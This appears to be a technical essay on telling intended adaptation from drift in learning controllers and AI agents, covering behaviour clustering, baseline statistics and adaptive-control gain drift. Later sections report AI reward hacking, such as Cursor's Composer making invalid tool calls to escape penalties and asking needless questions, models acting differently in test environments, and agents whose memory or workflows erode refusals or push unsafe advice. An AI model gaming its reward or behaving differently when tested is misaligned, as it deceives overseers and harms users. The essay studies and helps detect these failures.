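A detector can find a new behaviour only if the behaviour changes at least one of the features the detector uses. If the engineer had recorded only the braking force, the stop at 0.3 metres would have been at the exact centre of the hard-stop cluster, and the detector would have classified it as ordinary.

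Averages can hide even large changes. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot's gait by six numbers, the share of time that each foot touches the ground. In a standard tripod gait, three feet push while the other three swing forward, so each foot is down about half the time. If the robot learned to hop with all six feet together, each foot could still be down half the time, and the two gaits would have the same six numbers.

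*Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (2014) uses finer features for a similar robot, recording whether each foot touches the ground at every time step. These features distinguish the hop from the tripod gait, but they can exaggerate differences. Starting the same tripod gait half a cycle later changes every entry, because the feet that were down are now up and those that were up are now down. Engineers would have to line up the cycles before comparing them.

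The robot recovered from damage about as well when Cully and colleagues used other features, including the tilt of its body and random selections of six features from a list of 63. A detector is more sensitive to the choice of features, because it has to pick up whichever behaviour is new, while the robot needed only one gait that worked.

Neural networks can learn features from recordings, so engineers don't have to choose them. However, a network trained on the baseline learns to describe baseline behaviour and may describe other behaviour badly. Some methods replace each segment with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes. There is always a nearest entry, even if it fits poorly, so a vehicle pushing a box might receive the code for slow driving. Engineers should therefore check how far each segment is from its code and how well the network can reconstruct the segment from that code.

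It also matters whether we describe the movements of each agent or of the whole group. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) clusters behaviour at both levels, using only recorded observations. Clustering at the group level could reveal that several vehicles have begun to block an aisle together, even though each one is making an ordinary stop.

### How well clusters match human judgement

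Engineers want clusters that people would recognise as behaviours. Researchers have found such clusters in reinforcement-learning agents without using labels, but there is little evidence of how well the clusters match independent human judgement.

Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to compress sequences of states and actions into a list of 16 or 128 codes, from which it had to predict later states. They then linked the codes in a graph and cut it into groups where the links were weak. The strength of a link between codes i and j depended on how often one followed the other and on the distance between them:

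wᵢⱼ = frequency of i → j + λ × ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²

The distance term is meant to group similar codes, but the formula as printed links codes more strongly the further apart they are. Anyone reusing the method should replace the term with one that decreases as distance increases.

The method found ten clusters in HalfCheetah, ten in the submarine game Seaquest and twelve in a small grid world with lava. Rishav and colleagues named the clusters after watching examples. Some names are specific, such as "crossing lava" and "filling oxygen", but seven of the twelve grid-world clusters describe some form of exploration or transition. They concede that the meaning of some clusters was hard to verify by eye, including one they had labelled as being stuck at an obstacle or wall. They also chose λ to make the clusters easy for people to interpret, and they report no test with independent observers. A person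 can make sense of many of the clusters, but it is unclear whether another person would have drawn the same boundaries.

Other results suggest that cluster boundaries are unstable. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), an attempt to reproduce an earlier study, checked each cluster by counting how many of its trajectories showed a named pattern. It recovered the original behaviours in a grid world, but its clusters for Seaquest and HalfCheetah differed from the original ones. One behaviour formed a cluster with 60 trajectories but not with 250, possibly because each cluster in the larger set covered a wider range of trajectories. A longer baseline record could likewise make a rare behaviour harder to see.

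The number of clusters also depends on a setting. *Learning from the Test* (2026) repeatedly merges the two most similar groups of trajectories, using a distance that allows for differences in timing, until the gap between groups exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold always reduced the number of behaviours, but a simulated walker had hundreds even at the highest threshold. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) chose the number with a score that favours compact, well-separated clusters. The score selected four clusters for 900 recordings of a learned agent, and one cluster contained only two recordings. Those two could show a rare strategy or just be odd runs, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

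*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (2022) first tried to learn without human labels a set of attributes for ranking behaviours, but the method produced no meaningful ordering. The paper concluded that the labels were necessary.

Engineers can test their own clusters by asking two people, who have not seen the clusters, to label a random sample of segments. Raw agreement is misleading when most segments show ordinary driving. If two observers each call 90 percent of segments ordinary, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

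κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 95 percent observed agreement, κ is 0.13 / 0.18, or 0.72. We can't expect the clusters to agree with the observers much better than the observers agree with each other. Labellers can disagree even when they share a set of definitions. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three language models labelled 523 passages from the records of AI agents, and all three gave the same full label to only 330.

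### What a baseline record can rule out

Even with perfect clusters, a behaviour missing from the baseline record may be one that the baseline would have shown eventually. If a behaviour has a rate of p per run, the chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 runs, this chance is 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1 percent

An engineer who sees no cases of a behaviour in 3,000 runs can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is at most about 0.1 percent. For n runs with no cases, the limit is about 3/n. At a rate of 0.1 percent, 10,000 later runs would show about ten cases even if the controller had learned nothing.

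Engineers can calculate how many cases would be too many to explain in this way. Let m be the number of later runs. If the rate has not changed, each case is equally likely to fall in any of the n + m runs, so the chance that all k cases fall in the later ones is

(m / (n + m))ᵏ

The table gives the smallest k for which this chance is below 5 percent, when none of the 3,000 baseline runs showed the behaviour.

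| Later runs | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 102 |

By this test, a single case is enough to classify a change as a new behaviour only if there have been fewer than about 158 later runs, however strange the case looks. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions have stayed the same. A baseline of 3,000 runs from the same 30 starting positions covers much less than 3,000 independent runs would.

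The limit of 0.1 percent applies to one behaviour that the engineer has named in advance, but a controller may have many rare behaviours. The Good-Turing estimate gives the combined rate of those not yet recorded. If each run shows one behaviour, the share of future runs that will show an unrecorded behaviour is roughly the number of behaviours recorded exactly once divided by the number of runs so far. If six behaviours each appeared once in 3,000 baseline runs, about 0.2 percent of further runs, or 20 in 10,000, should show an unrecorded behaviour even if the controller learns nothing.

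More runs of the saved baseline would lower these limits, but reducing 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent takes 300,000 runs. Repeating the situations in which the behaviour occurred is usually quicker. Suppose the current vehicle pushes the box in 30 of 100 simulated repeats of one situation, and the baseline does so in none of another 100. The baseline's rate in that situation is at most about 3 percent, so the difference is clear after 200 runs.

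Engineers can also search for situations that might provoke the behaviour. *RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) defines a behaviour as a function that gives each trajectory a number, such as how jerky it is or how close it comes to an obstacle. The method samples situations that are likely in normal use and lead to the chosen behaviour. If such a search on the saved baseline finds a pushed box, the behaviour is not new, although the original record missed it. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that the behaviour is new, because the search may have missed the situations that provoke it.

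### A surprising gait that was already on record

Cully and colleagues used a search of this general kind to build a record of behaviours before deployment. They designed their two-stage method to keep a six-legged robot walking after damage, without having to diagnose what had broken.

Before deployment, a program uses a simulator to fill a map of possible gaits. The map has five levels, from 0 to 100 percent, for the share of time each of the six feet touches the ground, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The program starts with random gaits, then repeatedly picks a stored gait, alters it at random and simulates the result. It stores the new gait if the matching cell is empty or holds a slower gait. After 40 million simulated gaits, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

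After being damaged, the robot tries the gait that looks most promising. It measures its speed, revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones, and chooses again. It stops when it has found a gait at least 90 percent as fast as the best it still expects to find. In tests with four kinds of leg damage, the robot typically needed 8 trials and about a minute. Its median speed was 0.17 to 0.24 metres a second, depending on the damage, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the standard tripod gait.

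One cell required a gait in which no foot touched the ground, and the researchers assumed it would stay empty. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, reports that the program filled it with a simulated robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

If a deployed robot with this map suddenly did the same, an observer would probably call it a new behaviour, and a comparison with the robot's previous walks in service would support that because none used this gait. But the gait and its predicted speed would already be in the map, so an engineer who had included the map in the baseline record could look them up. Learning would have changed only which stored gait the robot selected.

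The map is still an incomplete record of what the robot might do. It keeps only the fastest gait in each cell, so it omits slower gaits with the same foot contacts, even very different ones. The simulated robot was also undamaged. With a leg missing, the same motor commands may produce different foot contacts, so the movement may belong in another cell or in none. Engineers should measure the gait the robot actually performs rather than assume it matches the one the robot selected.

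### Why "emergent" does not mean new

People often describe unexpected behaviour as emergent, but the usual definitions of that word don't depend on what the baseline did.

Zhou and colleagues call a behaviour intentional if the controller's objective explicitly rewards it, and emergent otherwise. For example, a robot arm rewarded only for getting close to a target may move smoothly towards some targets and jerkily towards others. The jerkiness is emergent, but the approved version may have shown it in every test. The elbow gait is also emergent, because the program rewarded speed and did not explicitly reward walking on elbows. If an objective explicitly rewards keeping clear of obstacles, and learning produces a wider clearance than the baseline ever kept, that behaviour is intentional but absent from the record.

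In an older sense of the word, an emergent property is one that a whole has and its components lack. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, calls this nominal emergence. No single motor can walk, so every gait is emergent in this sense, including those the engineers approved.

Researchers who study self-organising systems, whose parts arrange themselves without central control, have tried to measure emergence from data. In *Quantitative Emergence*, Fisch, Janicke and colleagues (2010) based their measure on divergences between probability distributions. In *Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime*, Tomforde, Kantert and Sick also use divergences, but to measure self-organisation, which they treat as separate from emergence. They use a symmetric form of the KL divergence to compare the messages that a system's parts exchange now with those from a reference period.

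One example is a network of traffic lights that exchange messages to determine which road gets a run of green signals. Around midday the main flow of traffic reverses, the lights coordinate again, and the pattern of messages changes. The divergence from the morning's messages rises even if the lights have repeated this pattern every day for a year.

A divergence can also be small when a behaviour is new. If the warehouse vehicle starts pushing a box in one approach out of 10,000, and never did so in the baseline, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.000035. The rise in late braking from 2 to 6 percent, which involves no new behaviour, gives 0.0054, about 150 times as much. A measure of this type also may not identify the source of a change. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) acknowledges that its measure of self-organisation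 is the same whether a system creates order or its environment imposes it.

Engineers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting what they compared instead of just calling the behaviour "emergent". If they write "absent from 3,000 baseline runs, seen in 15 of 10,000 later runs", a reviewer can judge how strong the evidence is.

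## Telling intended adaptation from drift

Intended adaptation and drift are both learned departures from the approved policy, so no measure of distance from that policy can tell them apart. For example, a warehouse vehicle that has learned to push boxes aside may have found a quicker way to clear an aisle, or it may be damaging goods to save a few seconds. The movement is equally far from the baseline in both cases.

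Engineers can't tell adaptation from drift using only the signal the controller learns from, because that signal usually improves during both. The parameters may be moving toward values that would cause a failure while the error is still shrinking, or the controller may have found a way nobody intended to raise its reward.

### A gain that never stops growing

Consider a boat that uses thrusters to hold its position against a current. Let x be its distance from its mark in metres, u the speed that the controller commands, and d the speed of the current. The distance changes at the rate

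x′ = u + d

The controller pushes back in proportion to the error, and learns how hard to push:

u = −kx, with k′ = x²

The number k is called the gain, and the learning rule raises it whenever the boat is off its mark. In still water the boat returns to the mark, x falls to zero and k stops growing.

In a steady current of 1 metre per second, x′ = 1 − kx. If k changes slowly compared with x, the two terms nearly balance and x ≈ 1/k. Then k′ ≈ 1/k², which gives

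k ≈ (3t)^(1/3)

after the first few seconds. No value of k brings the error to exactly zero, so the gain keeps growing. Sanei and French, in *Projections or Dead-Zones*, analyse this learning rule for a wider class of systems. They prove that under a constant disturbance the error goes to zero if and only if the gain goes to infinity.

Real thrusters respond late. Suppose each command takes effect 0.1 seconds after the measurement behind it. Treating k as constant over a few swings of the boat, an oscillation can sustain itself when the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, which happens when

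k × 0.1 = π/2, or k ≈ 15.7

Above that value the oscillation grows. The gain gets there at t ≈ 15.7³ / 3 ≈ 1,290 seconds, or about 21 minutes.

| Time (seconds) | Gain k | Distance from the mark (metres) | Longest delay the loop tolerates (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 0.069 | 0.11 |
| 1,290 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 0.10 |

The swings grow slowly at first. But larger swings increase x², which raises k faster, and the rule cannot lower k.

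Anyone watching the boat's position would have seen it improve for 21 minutes. The log of commands would also have looked normal, because kx stays close to 1 and so the controller commands about 1 metre per second against the current the whole time. A probe would have revealed the change, since the controller's command for a boat 1 metre off its mark is 6.7 metres per second after 100 seconds and 14.4 after 1,000. The last column of the table would also have revealed it, and engineers can calculate that column from k before anything goes wrong.

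Other adaptation rules have the same problem. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues found in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985) that, in the adaptive algorithms of the time, a persistent disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, could raise the gain without bound. The high gain then excites fast behaviour that the designers left out of their model, such as the boat's delay. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) gives a simulated example in which the learned parameters grow without bound while the controller still performs very well.

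### Drift that stays hidden until conditions change

Many adaptive controllers estimate the properties of the system they control instead of adjusting a gain directly. Suppose a controller has to learn a and b in

y = a × w₁ + b × w₂

and both true values are 1. In calm operation both inputs, w₁ and w₂, equal 1, so the data show only that a + b = 2. The estimates a = 5 and b = −3 fit perfectly, and small disturbances can carry the controller there. If the inputs then change to 1 and −1, the true output is 0 but the controller predicts 8. Control engineers call such a sudden error a burst.

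Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. It requires the inputs to vary enough, in every period of some fixed length T, to determine all the parameters. With w as the list of inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

(1/T) ∫ w wᵀ dt

must stay above some fixed positive number. This eigenvalue measures how much the data reveal about the least-tested combination of parameters. It is 0 if both inputs always equal 1, and it is 1 if the inputs spend half their time at (1, 1) and half at (1, −1).

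Tsakalis (1997) proves in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* that without this condition, an arbitrarily small disturbance can drive a wide class of estimators to the wrong values. The size of the worst burst depends mainly on the strength of the inputs and on how wide a range of parameter values the designers allow, so making the disturbance smaller hardly reduces it.

In one simulation, Tsakalis alternated 85 time units of weak signals and a small disturbance with 15 time units of a strong signal and no disturbance. The correct parameters were (1, −1), but during the weak phases the estimates moved close to (1, 4), where the controlled system is unstable. Each strong phase then began with a large burst, and the bursts did not die out as the cycle repeated.

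An investigator could easily blame such a burst on the change in conditions just before it, although the parameters went wrong during the quiet period before that change. Testing saved copies of the controller on strong, varied inputs would show when the damage began.

Engineers can also add excitation on purpose, as the team testing a learning controller on the Cessna did with small regular movements. The added movement disturbs the work and wears the machinery. Rohrs and colleagues warn that excitation is no "panacea", because the inputs that caused instability in their analysis met the usual tests for excitation. The signals also have to be strong at low frequencies, where the designers' model is accurate. Extra movement would do harm on the boat, because it would increase x² and make k grow faster.

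### What the remedies cost

Engineers usually prevent parameter drift by changing the learning rule. A dead zone stops learning while the error is small, projection keeps each parameter within a fixed range, and sigma modification makes parameters decay towards zero. The table shows each method applied to the boat with its 0.1-second delay.

| Remedy | Setting | Current of 1 m/s | Current of 2 m/s | Cost |
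|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | No learning while the error is below 0.1 m | k stops at 10 | k heads for 20, so the loop becomes unstable | The controller never learns from errors below 0.1 m |
| Projection | k cannot exceed 12 | k stops at 12 | k stops at 12, with twice the error | k cannot rise further if a weak thruster makes that necessary |
| Sigma modification | k′ = x² − 0.001k | k settles at 10 | k heads for 15.9, just past the limit | k fades in still water and has to be learned again |

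The dead zone works only if the engineers know how strong the current can be. On the F-15, the dead zone also blocked a weight change that would have reduced the roll oscillation. Tsakalis found a similar drawback in simulation, where a dead zone made the bursts much smaller but significantly increased the error when the signals were strong.

Projection requires engineers to know which parameter values the controller might need. In *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*, Sanei and French (2004) compare projection with a dead zone on worst-case performance, measured by the error, the control effort and how abruptly the control changes. A dead zone performs better if the permitted parameter range is far too wide, while projection can perform better if the engineers have greatly overestimated the disturbance. Engineers should therefore prefer the remedy that relies on the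 quantity they know better.

Sigma modification needs neither bound, but it can leave a permanent error. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, study a system that is unstable without control and has one unknown parameter, θ. With θ = 3 and their controller settings, their formula gives a resting error of 0.31 instead of zero, even with no disturbance. The error depends on θ, so designers can't calculate it in advance.

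A newer method combines a dead zone with a control law whose correction grows faster than the error. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, prove that it brings the error down to a level the designers choose and stops the gain from drifting, without known bounds on the disturbance or the parameters. This proof covers systems where the control can directly oppose the disturbance. The final gain still depends on the unknown disturbance, and the proof doesn't include a control delay, so the gain could settle at a value too high for a boat with slow thrusters.

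*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) compares the dead zone with early stopping, in which developers end training when the error on a separate dataset starts to rise. Early stopping has an advantage for detecting drift because it relies on a measurement that the learning rule does not optimise.

### Learning that exploits its reward

Reward hacking is learning that raises the reward in a way the designers didn't want. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, did this when it began asking questions to avoid risky edits. Jackson and colleagues describe a second case. Composer has to call a tool to read a file or run a command, and training originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it was never penalised for those failures.

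Suppose, for example, that the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and that Composer succeeds at a task with probability p. Trying yields an average reward of 2p − 1. A broken call in effect yields 0 because the example is discarded, so it is better than trying whenever p is below 50 percent. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example they then yield −1, which is never better than trying.

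The clarifying questions needed a different solution, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. If a question costs c, asking is better than editing when

2p − 1 < −c, or p < (1 − c) / 2

With no penalty for asking, Composer should ask whenever its chance of success is below 50 percent. A penalty of 0.4 lowers that threshold to 30 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the change they made to the reward, but any such change requires somebody to decide how many questions are too many, which the original reward left open.

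Monitoring how often Composer made edits revealed that it was asking too many questions. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the broken calls were found, but a count of invalid calls would have shown them. Both problems changed a simple count of what the agent was doing, so engineers should track such counts alongside the reward and look for an explanation when, for example, a coding agent's reward rises while it makes fewer edits.

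To find out whether live learning helped, Cursor ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one. With the retrained Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. Because both versions ran at once, a change in the users can't explain the difference. But Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say whether these measures also fed into the reward. If the measures did, the test shows that training improved what it was optimizing, which is weaker evidence that users were better off.

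Jackson and colleagues argue that although live learning gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, it also makes hacking easier to catch, because real users complain when a model cheats, whereas a simulation gives it a higher score. The researchers treat each exploit as a bug report about the training system. Their argument is persuasive for faults that users notice quickly, but Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour, and a security flaw in its code might go unnoticed for months.

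These two repairs did not end the problem. Cursor reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, also showed unexpected reward hacking when it trained on large numbers of synthetic coding tasks.

### True reward and distance from the baseline

If exploiting a reward takes a large departure from the baseline, a limit on distance might prevent it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes with distance in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller proxy models learned to imitate its preferences, and the researchers then optimised language models against the proxies. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

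R = d × (α − β log d), where d = √KL

The change in true reward since deployment can be modelled as d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence of the current policy from the initial one, and α and β depend on the proxy reward. True reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at a divergence of 7.4 nats, and true reward is back at the initial policy's level by 55 nats. True reward is about the same at 1 nat as at 24 nats, although further learning raises it at 1 nat and lowers it at 24.

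The position of the peak depends on the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. They point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either score. A very small but targeted change could also alter behaviour substantially. They therefore advise against using KL to compare different optimisation methods.

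*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward has a single turning point as distance grows, for best-of-n and similar methods. The theory allows true reward to fall first and rise later, as well as the reverse, so an early drop in true reward does not prove drift.

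The distance at which learning stops helping also depends on how much feedback the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between answers, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the baseline can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. If p is 1, the logarithm is 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data does not even double the useful distance.

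They tested the relation with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted dependence on M accounted for about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak true reward. But their theory assumes that the choice of comparisons does not depend on the rewards, whereas a deployed controller's feedback comes from its own behaviour. They leave adaptive feedback collection, human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

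Engineers should therefore check the true outcome when the controller exceeds a distance limit. They can't infer the result of that check from the limit, and a limit that suits one reward model may be wrong for another.

Signals inside the network may also help distinguish intended adaptation from drift. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared groups of eight responses that exploited the reward with groups of eight normal ones and found clear differences in the language model's hidden states. The researchers already knew which responses were which, so the result doesn't show that the method would recognise a new kind of exploit.

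### Five criteria for an intended change

Engineers can tell intended adaptation from drift more reliably by combining several of the following criteria, because each can fail but they fail in different situations.

Before release, the designers should declare which changes they will accept. For the warehouse vehicle, they might allow it to stop anywhere between 0.5 and 2 metres from an obstacle but forbid it to touch goods. For the boat, they might require the loop to tolerate a delay of at least 0.15 seconds. In that case, k would break the limit after about 380 seconds, long before any oscillation. Limits written after a change appears are much weaker evidence, because people may fit them to whatever the controller has learned.

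Declared limits cover only what somebody thought to include. If the vehicle's limits don't mention contact with boxes, a check against them won't flag the vehicle for pushing boxes. On the F-15, every weight stayed within its permitted range while the pilot was struggling with the roll oscillation. Limits can also reject useful learning. If designers set a pendulum's maximum torque when its joint is clean, the controller may have to exceed that limit once the joint rusts.

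The change should also improve an outcome that the controller doesn't learn from. If the vehicle learns from delivery times, engineers can check damage claims and near misses. If a coding agent learns from users' immediate reactions, they can count the bugs people find in its code three months later.

Such a measure loses its independence if developers use it to choose which versions to release. If they test ten equally good checkpoints and release the one with the best score, that score will on average be too high by about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the measurement noise. They then need another measure that they didn't use to make the choice. A controller may also behave differently during the test. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment and act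 differently there. Measuring outcomes from real use avoids this problem but takes longer.

A third test is whether learning settles. After a single change in conditions, such as the socks on the model car's wheels, a controller that is adapting should eventually stop changing much. The boat's gain, k, never stops growing, but the growth is easy to miss because k rises by only 9 percent between 1,000 seconds and the start of the instability. Plotting k³ against time gives a straight line, which makes the growth obvious.

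An agent's behaviour can stabilise even when it is reward hacking. For example, an agent that answers every request with a question has nothing more to learn from a reward that never penalises questions. A controller tracking steady wear, however, has to keep changing for as long as the wear continues. Engineers should therefore compare the pace of learning with the pace of change in the environment.

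Fourth, engineers should test the learned policy in the old conditions, as in the two-by-two comparison of policies and floors. A controller that gets better in the new conditions and no worse in the old ones has probably learned something useful. But the boat's controller passes this test after 1,000 seconds, because with a gain of 14.4 it also holds its position well in still water. The vehicle that learned to brake early on a slippery floor fails, because it became less reliable on the old floor. That loss matters only if the company will use the old floor again.

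The last criterion is whether the change reverses when its cause is removed. If the company resurfaces the slippery floor, a vehicle that was adapting to it should go back to braking later. The boat's gain, k, stays at 14.4 after the current stops, which shows that it is not tracking the conditions.

Reversal is better evidence of what caused a change than of whether anyone wanted it. A coding agent may stop asking needless questions as soon as its developers correct the reward, but the questions were still drift. With sigma modification, k declines after the current stops, whether or not the rise in k was useful. Some valuable learning should not reverse at all, such as a safer route that the vehicle found because an aisle was blocked. The test can also be dangerous. In Tsakalis's simulation, the bursts came just as the disturbance stopped and the signal grew stronger. Engineers should first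 try the test on a copy of the controller in a simulator.

The criteria differ in importance, so a change should not be judged by how many it passes. After 1,000 seconds the boat has its smallest error yet and does well in still water, but its shrinking tolerance for delay outweighs both. A violated safety limit should normally decide the matter. If the change stays within every limit, the independent outcome deserves the most weight, because it comes closest to measuring the declared purpose. The other three tests mainly help explain a change, and a result that contradicts the engineers' explanation is a reason to investigate further.

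### When people disagree about what was intended

These criteria assume that somebody can say what the controller is for. A vehicle's designers may never have considered whether it should push boxes. The warehouse manager may welcome the faster deliveries while the packers object to the damage. Measurement can establish how much time the vehicle saves and how many boxes it breaks, but not whether the time saved justifies the damage.

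Composer's questions are a mild case of this. Cursor wanted some questions and not others, and its users probably differ in which ones they want. A programmer who knows exactly what to build may find most questions a nuisance, whereas a beginner may depend on them. Suppose a version that asks fewer questions raises the share of accepted edits by 5 percentage points among experienced users, who make 80 percent of requests, and lowers it by 10 points among beginners, who make the rest. The average rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so an overall A/B test would report an improvement. Engineers should report the results for each group, because the average hides the conflict between them.

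Separate versions could reduce the conflict. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. Each organisation could then declare its own purpose and limits, and the same change might count as adaptation for one and drift for another. But each version would need its own baseline and would gather less data, so changes would take longer to detect.

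People also change their minds once they have seen what a controller does. A manager who never thought about pushing boxes may decide that it is a good idea for empty cartons. That decision is legitimate, but it doesn't mean the behaviour was intended when it appeared. If engineers relabel as intended every change that somebody later likes, their records will make it look as if learning always stays within its limits. They should instead write "not intended, accepted later", with the date, the reason and the name of the person who accepted it. They can then add the new rule for cartons to the declared limits and judge later changes against it.

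A written purpose helps most when it ranks the goals, for example by putting people's safety first, undamaged goods second and speed third. Under that ranking, a vehicle that saves time by breaking boxes has drifted, even if most of its users like it. The packers and the manager can still argue about the ranking, but they can do so before release, when no popular new behaviour is in use yet.

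## When an agent learns through memory and tools

A customer-service agent built on a language model can start giving unjustified refunds without any change to its weights, the parameters of its neural network. The model's output depends on its weights and on the text it receives, and the agent's own notes are part of that text. Its policy is therefore

π_θ(a | s, m)

where s is the current request and m is whatever the agent has loaded from memory. If learning changes m and leaves θ alone, the action probabilities can change while the distance between the old and new parameters is exactly zero.

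An agent can learn in this way by storing past cases, writing instructions to itself or making tools. In an example of a stored case from *COUNTERMEM* (2026), an agent has to find people aged at least 18 in a database and wrongly searches for "age > 18". It tests "age >= 18", sees a better result, and saves the correction with a note that it applies to "at least" queries. The agent then gets later queries of that kind right. Without the note, it might also wrongly change queries for people strictly over 18.

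OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, stores instructions for itself in plain text files. According to *ASTELD* (2026), SOUL.md contains its personality and guidelines, MEMORY.md contains its accumulated knowledge, and both load into the model's context at startup. The agent can edit these files, so its edits in one session can change how it behaves in the next. A tool is a program that the agent writes and saves for reuse. Its effects depend on its code, which the model may not reread.

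Engineers who run a probe set on the model alone will also find no change, because the learning is stored in the agent's memory and tools. They have to load these first. Comparing the text of two memory files helps, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting "not" from "do not offer refunds" changes one word but reverses the instruction. An effect can also appear only after enough text has built up. In a test from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent began applying a memorised doubling rule to an altered question once its memory held 12 demonstrations.

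### The misevolution experiments

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that takes an agent in an unintended and harmful direction. They tested four ways this might happen: retraining the model, accumulating memory, making or adopting tools, and changing the workflow (the order of steps an agent follows). Only retraining changes the model's weights.

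In the first memory experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and saved strategies from them. Before it had any memory, the agent refused 99.4 percent of 160 requests for malicious code and complied harmfully with 0.6 percent. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4 percent of the same requests and complied harmfully with 20.6 percent. The remaining quarter of its answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

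For the workflow route, an automatic search improved the steps that an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B used to solve programming problems. The search produced a workflow that writes three independent drafts and combines them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and harmful answers rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to favour the more detailed draft, which was often the harmful one. If each draft independently had a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals in 0.363³ = 4.8 percent of cases. This is close to the observed 5.6 percent, which supports their explanation. The model may have refused as often as before in individual drafts, but the new workflow discarded most of those refusals.

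The tool experiments used 25 pairs of tasks and eight models. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive file, and could save a tool for doing so. It then had to unpack another archive, which might contain a file path designed to overwrite system files. The second task ended unsafely in 56 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model, and in 65.5 percent on average. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. The differences between models mean little, because with 25 cases a single case changes a model's rate by 4 points.

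Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents based on six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3 percent. This shows how an agent could acquire a dangerous tool, but it does not measure change, since the agents had learned nothing beforehand.

### Learning to please the feedback signal

Suppose a customer-service agent's memory holds ten past complaints. The agent settled five with a refund, and customers rated each of those five stars. In the other five it explained the shop's rules, and customers rated each three stars. When the next complaint arrives, the agent retrieves these cases and finds that refunds earn better ratings. It offers a refund, receives five stars and stores another case that favours refunds. Customers like a refund whether or not the shop owes them one, and the ratings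 never reflect the shop's losses. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking. It resembles the exploits that Composer learned through weight updates, but here what the agent learned is in its memory, where anyone can read it.

The researchers tested this with 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each consisting of a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. Seven leading models took an unsafe action in about 72 percent of cases on average, and never did so without the history. In one medical case, an agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Because the researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut attractive, the rates measure how readily models follow a misleading memory, not how often one forms after deployment.

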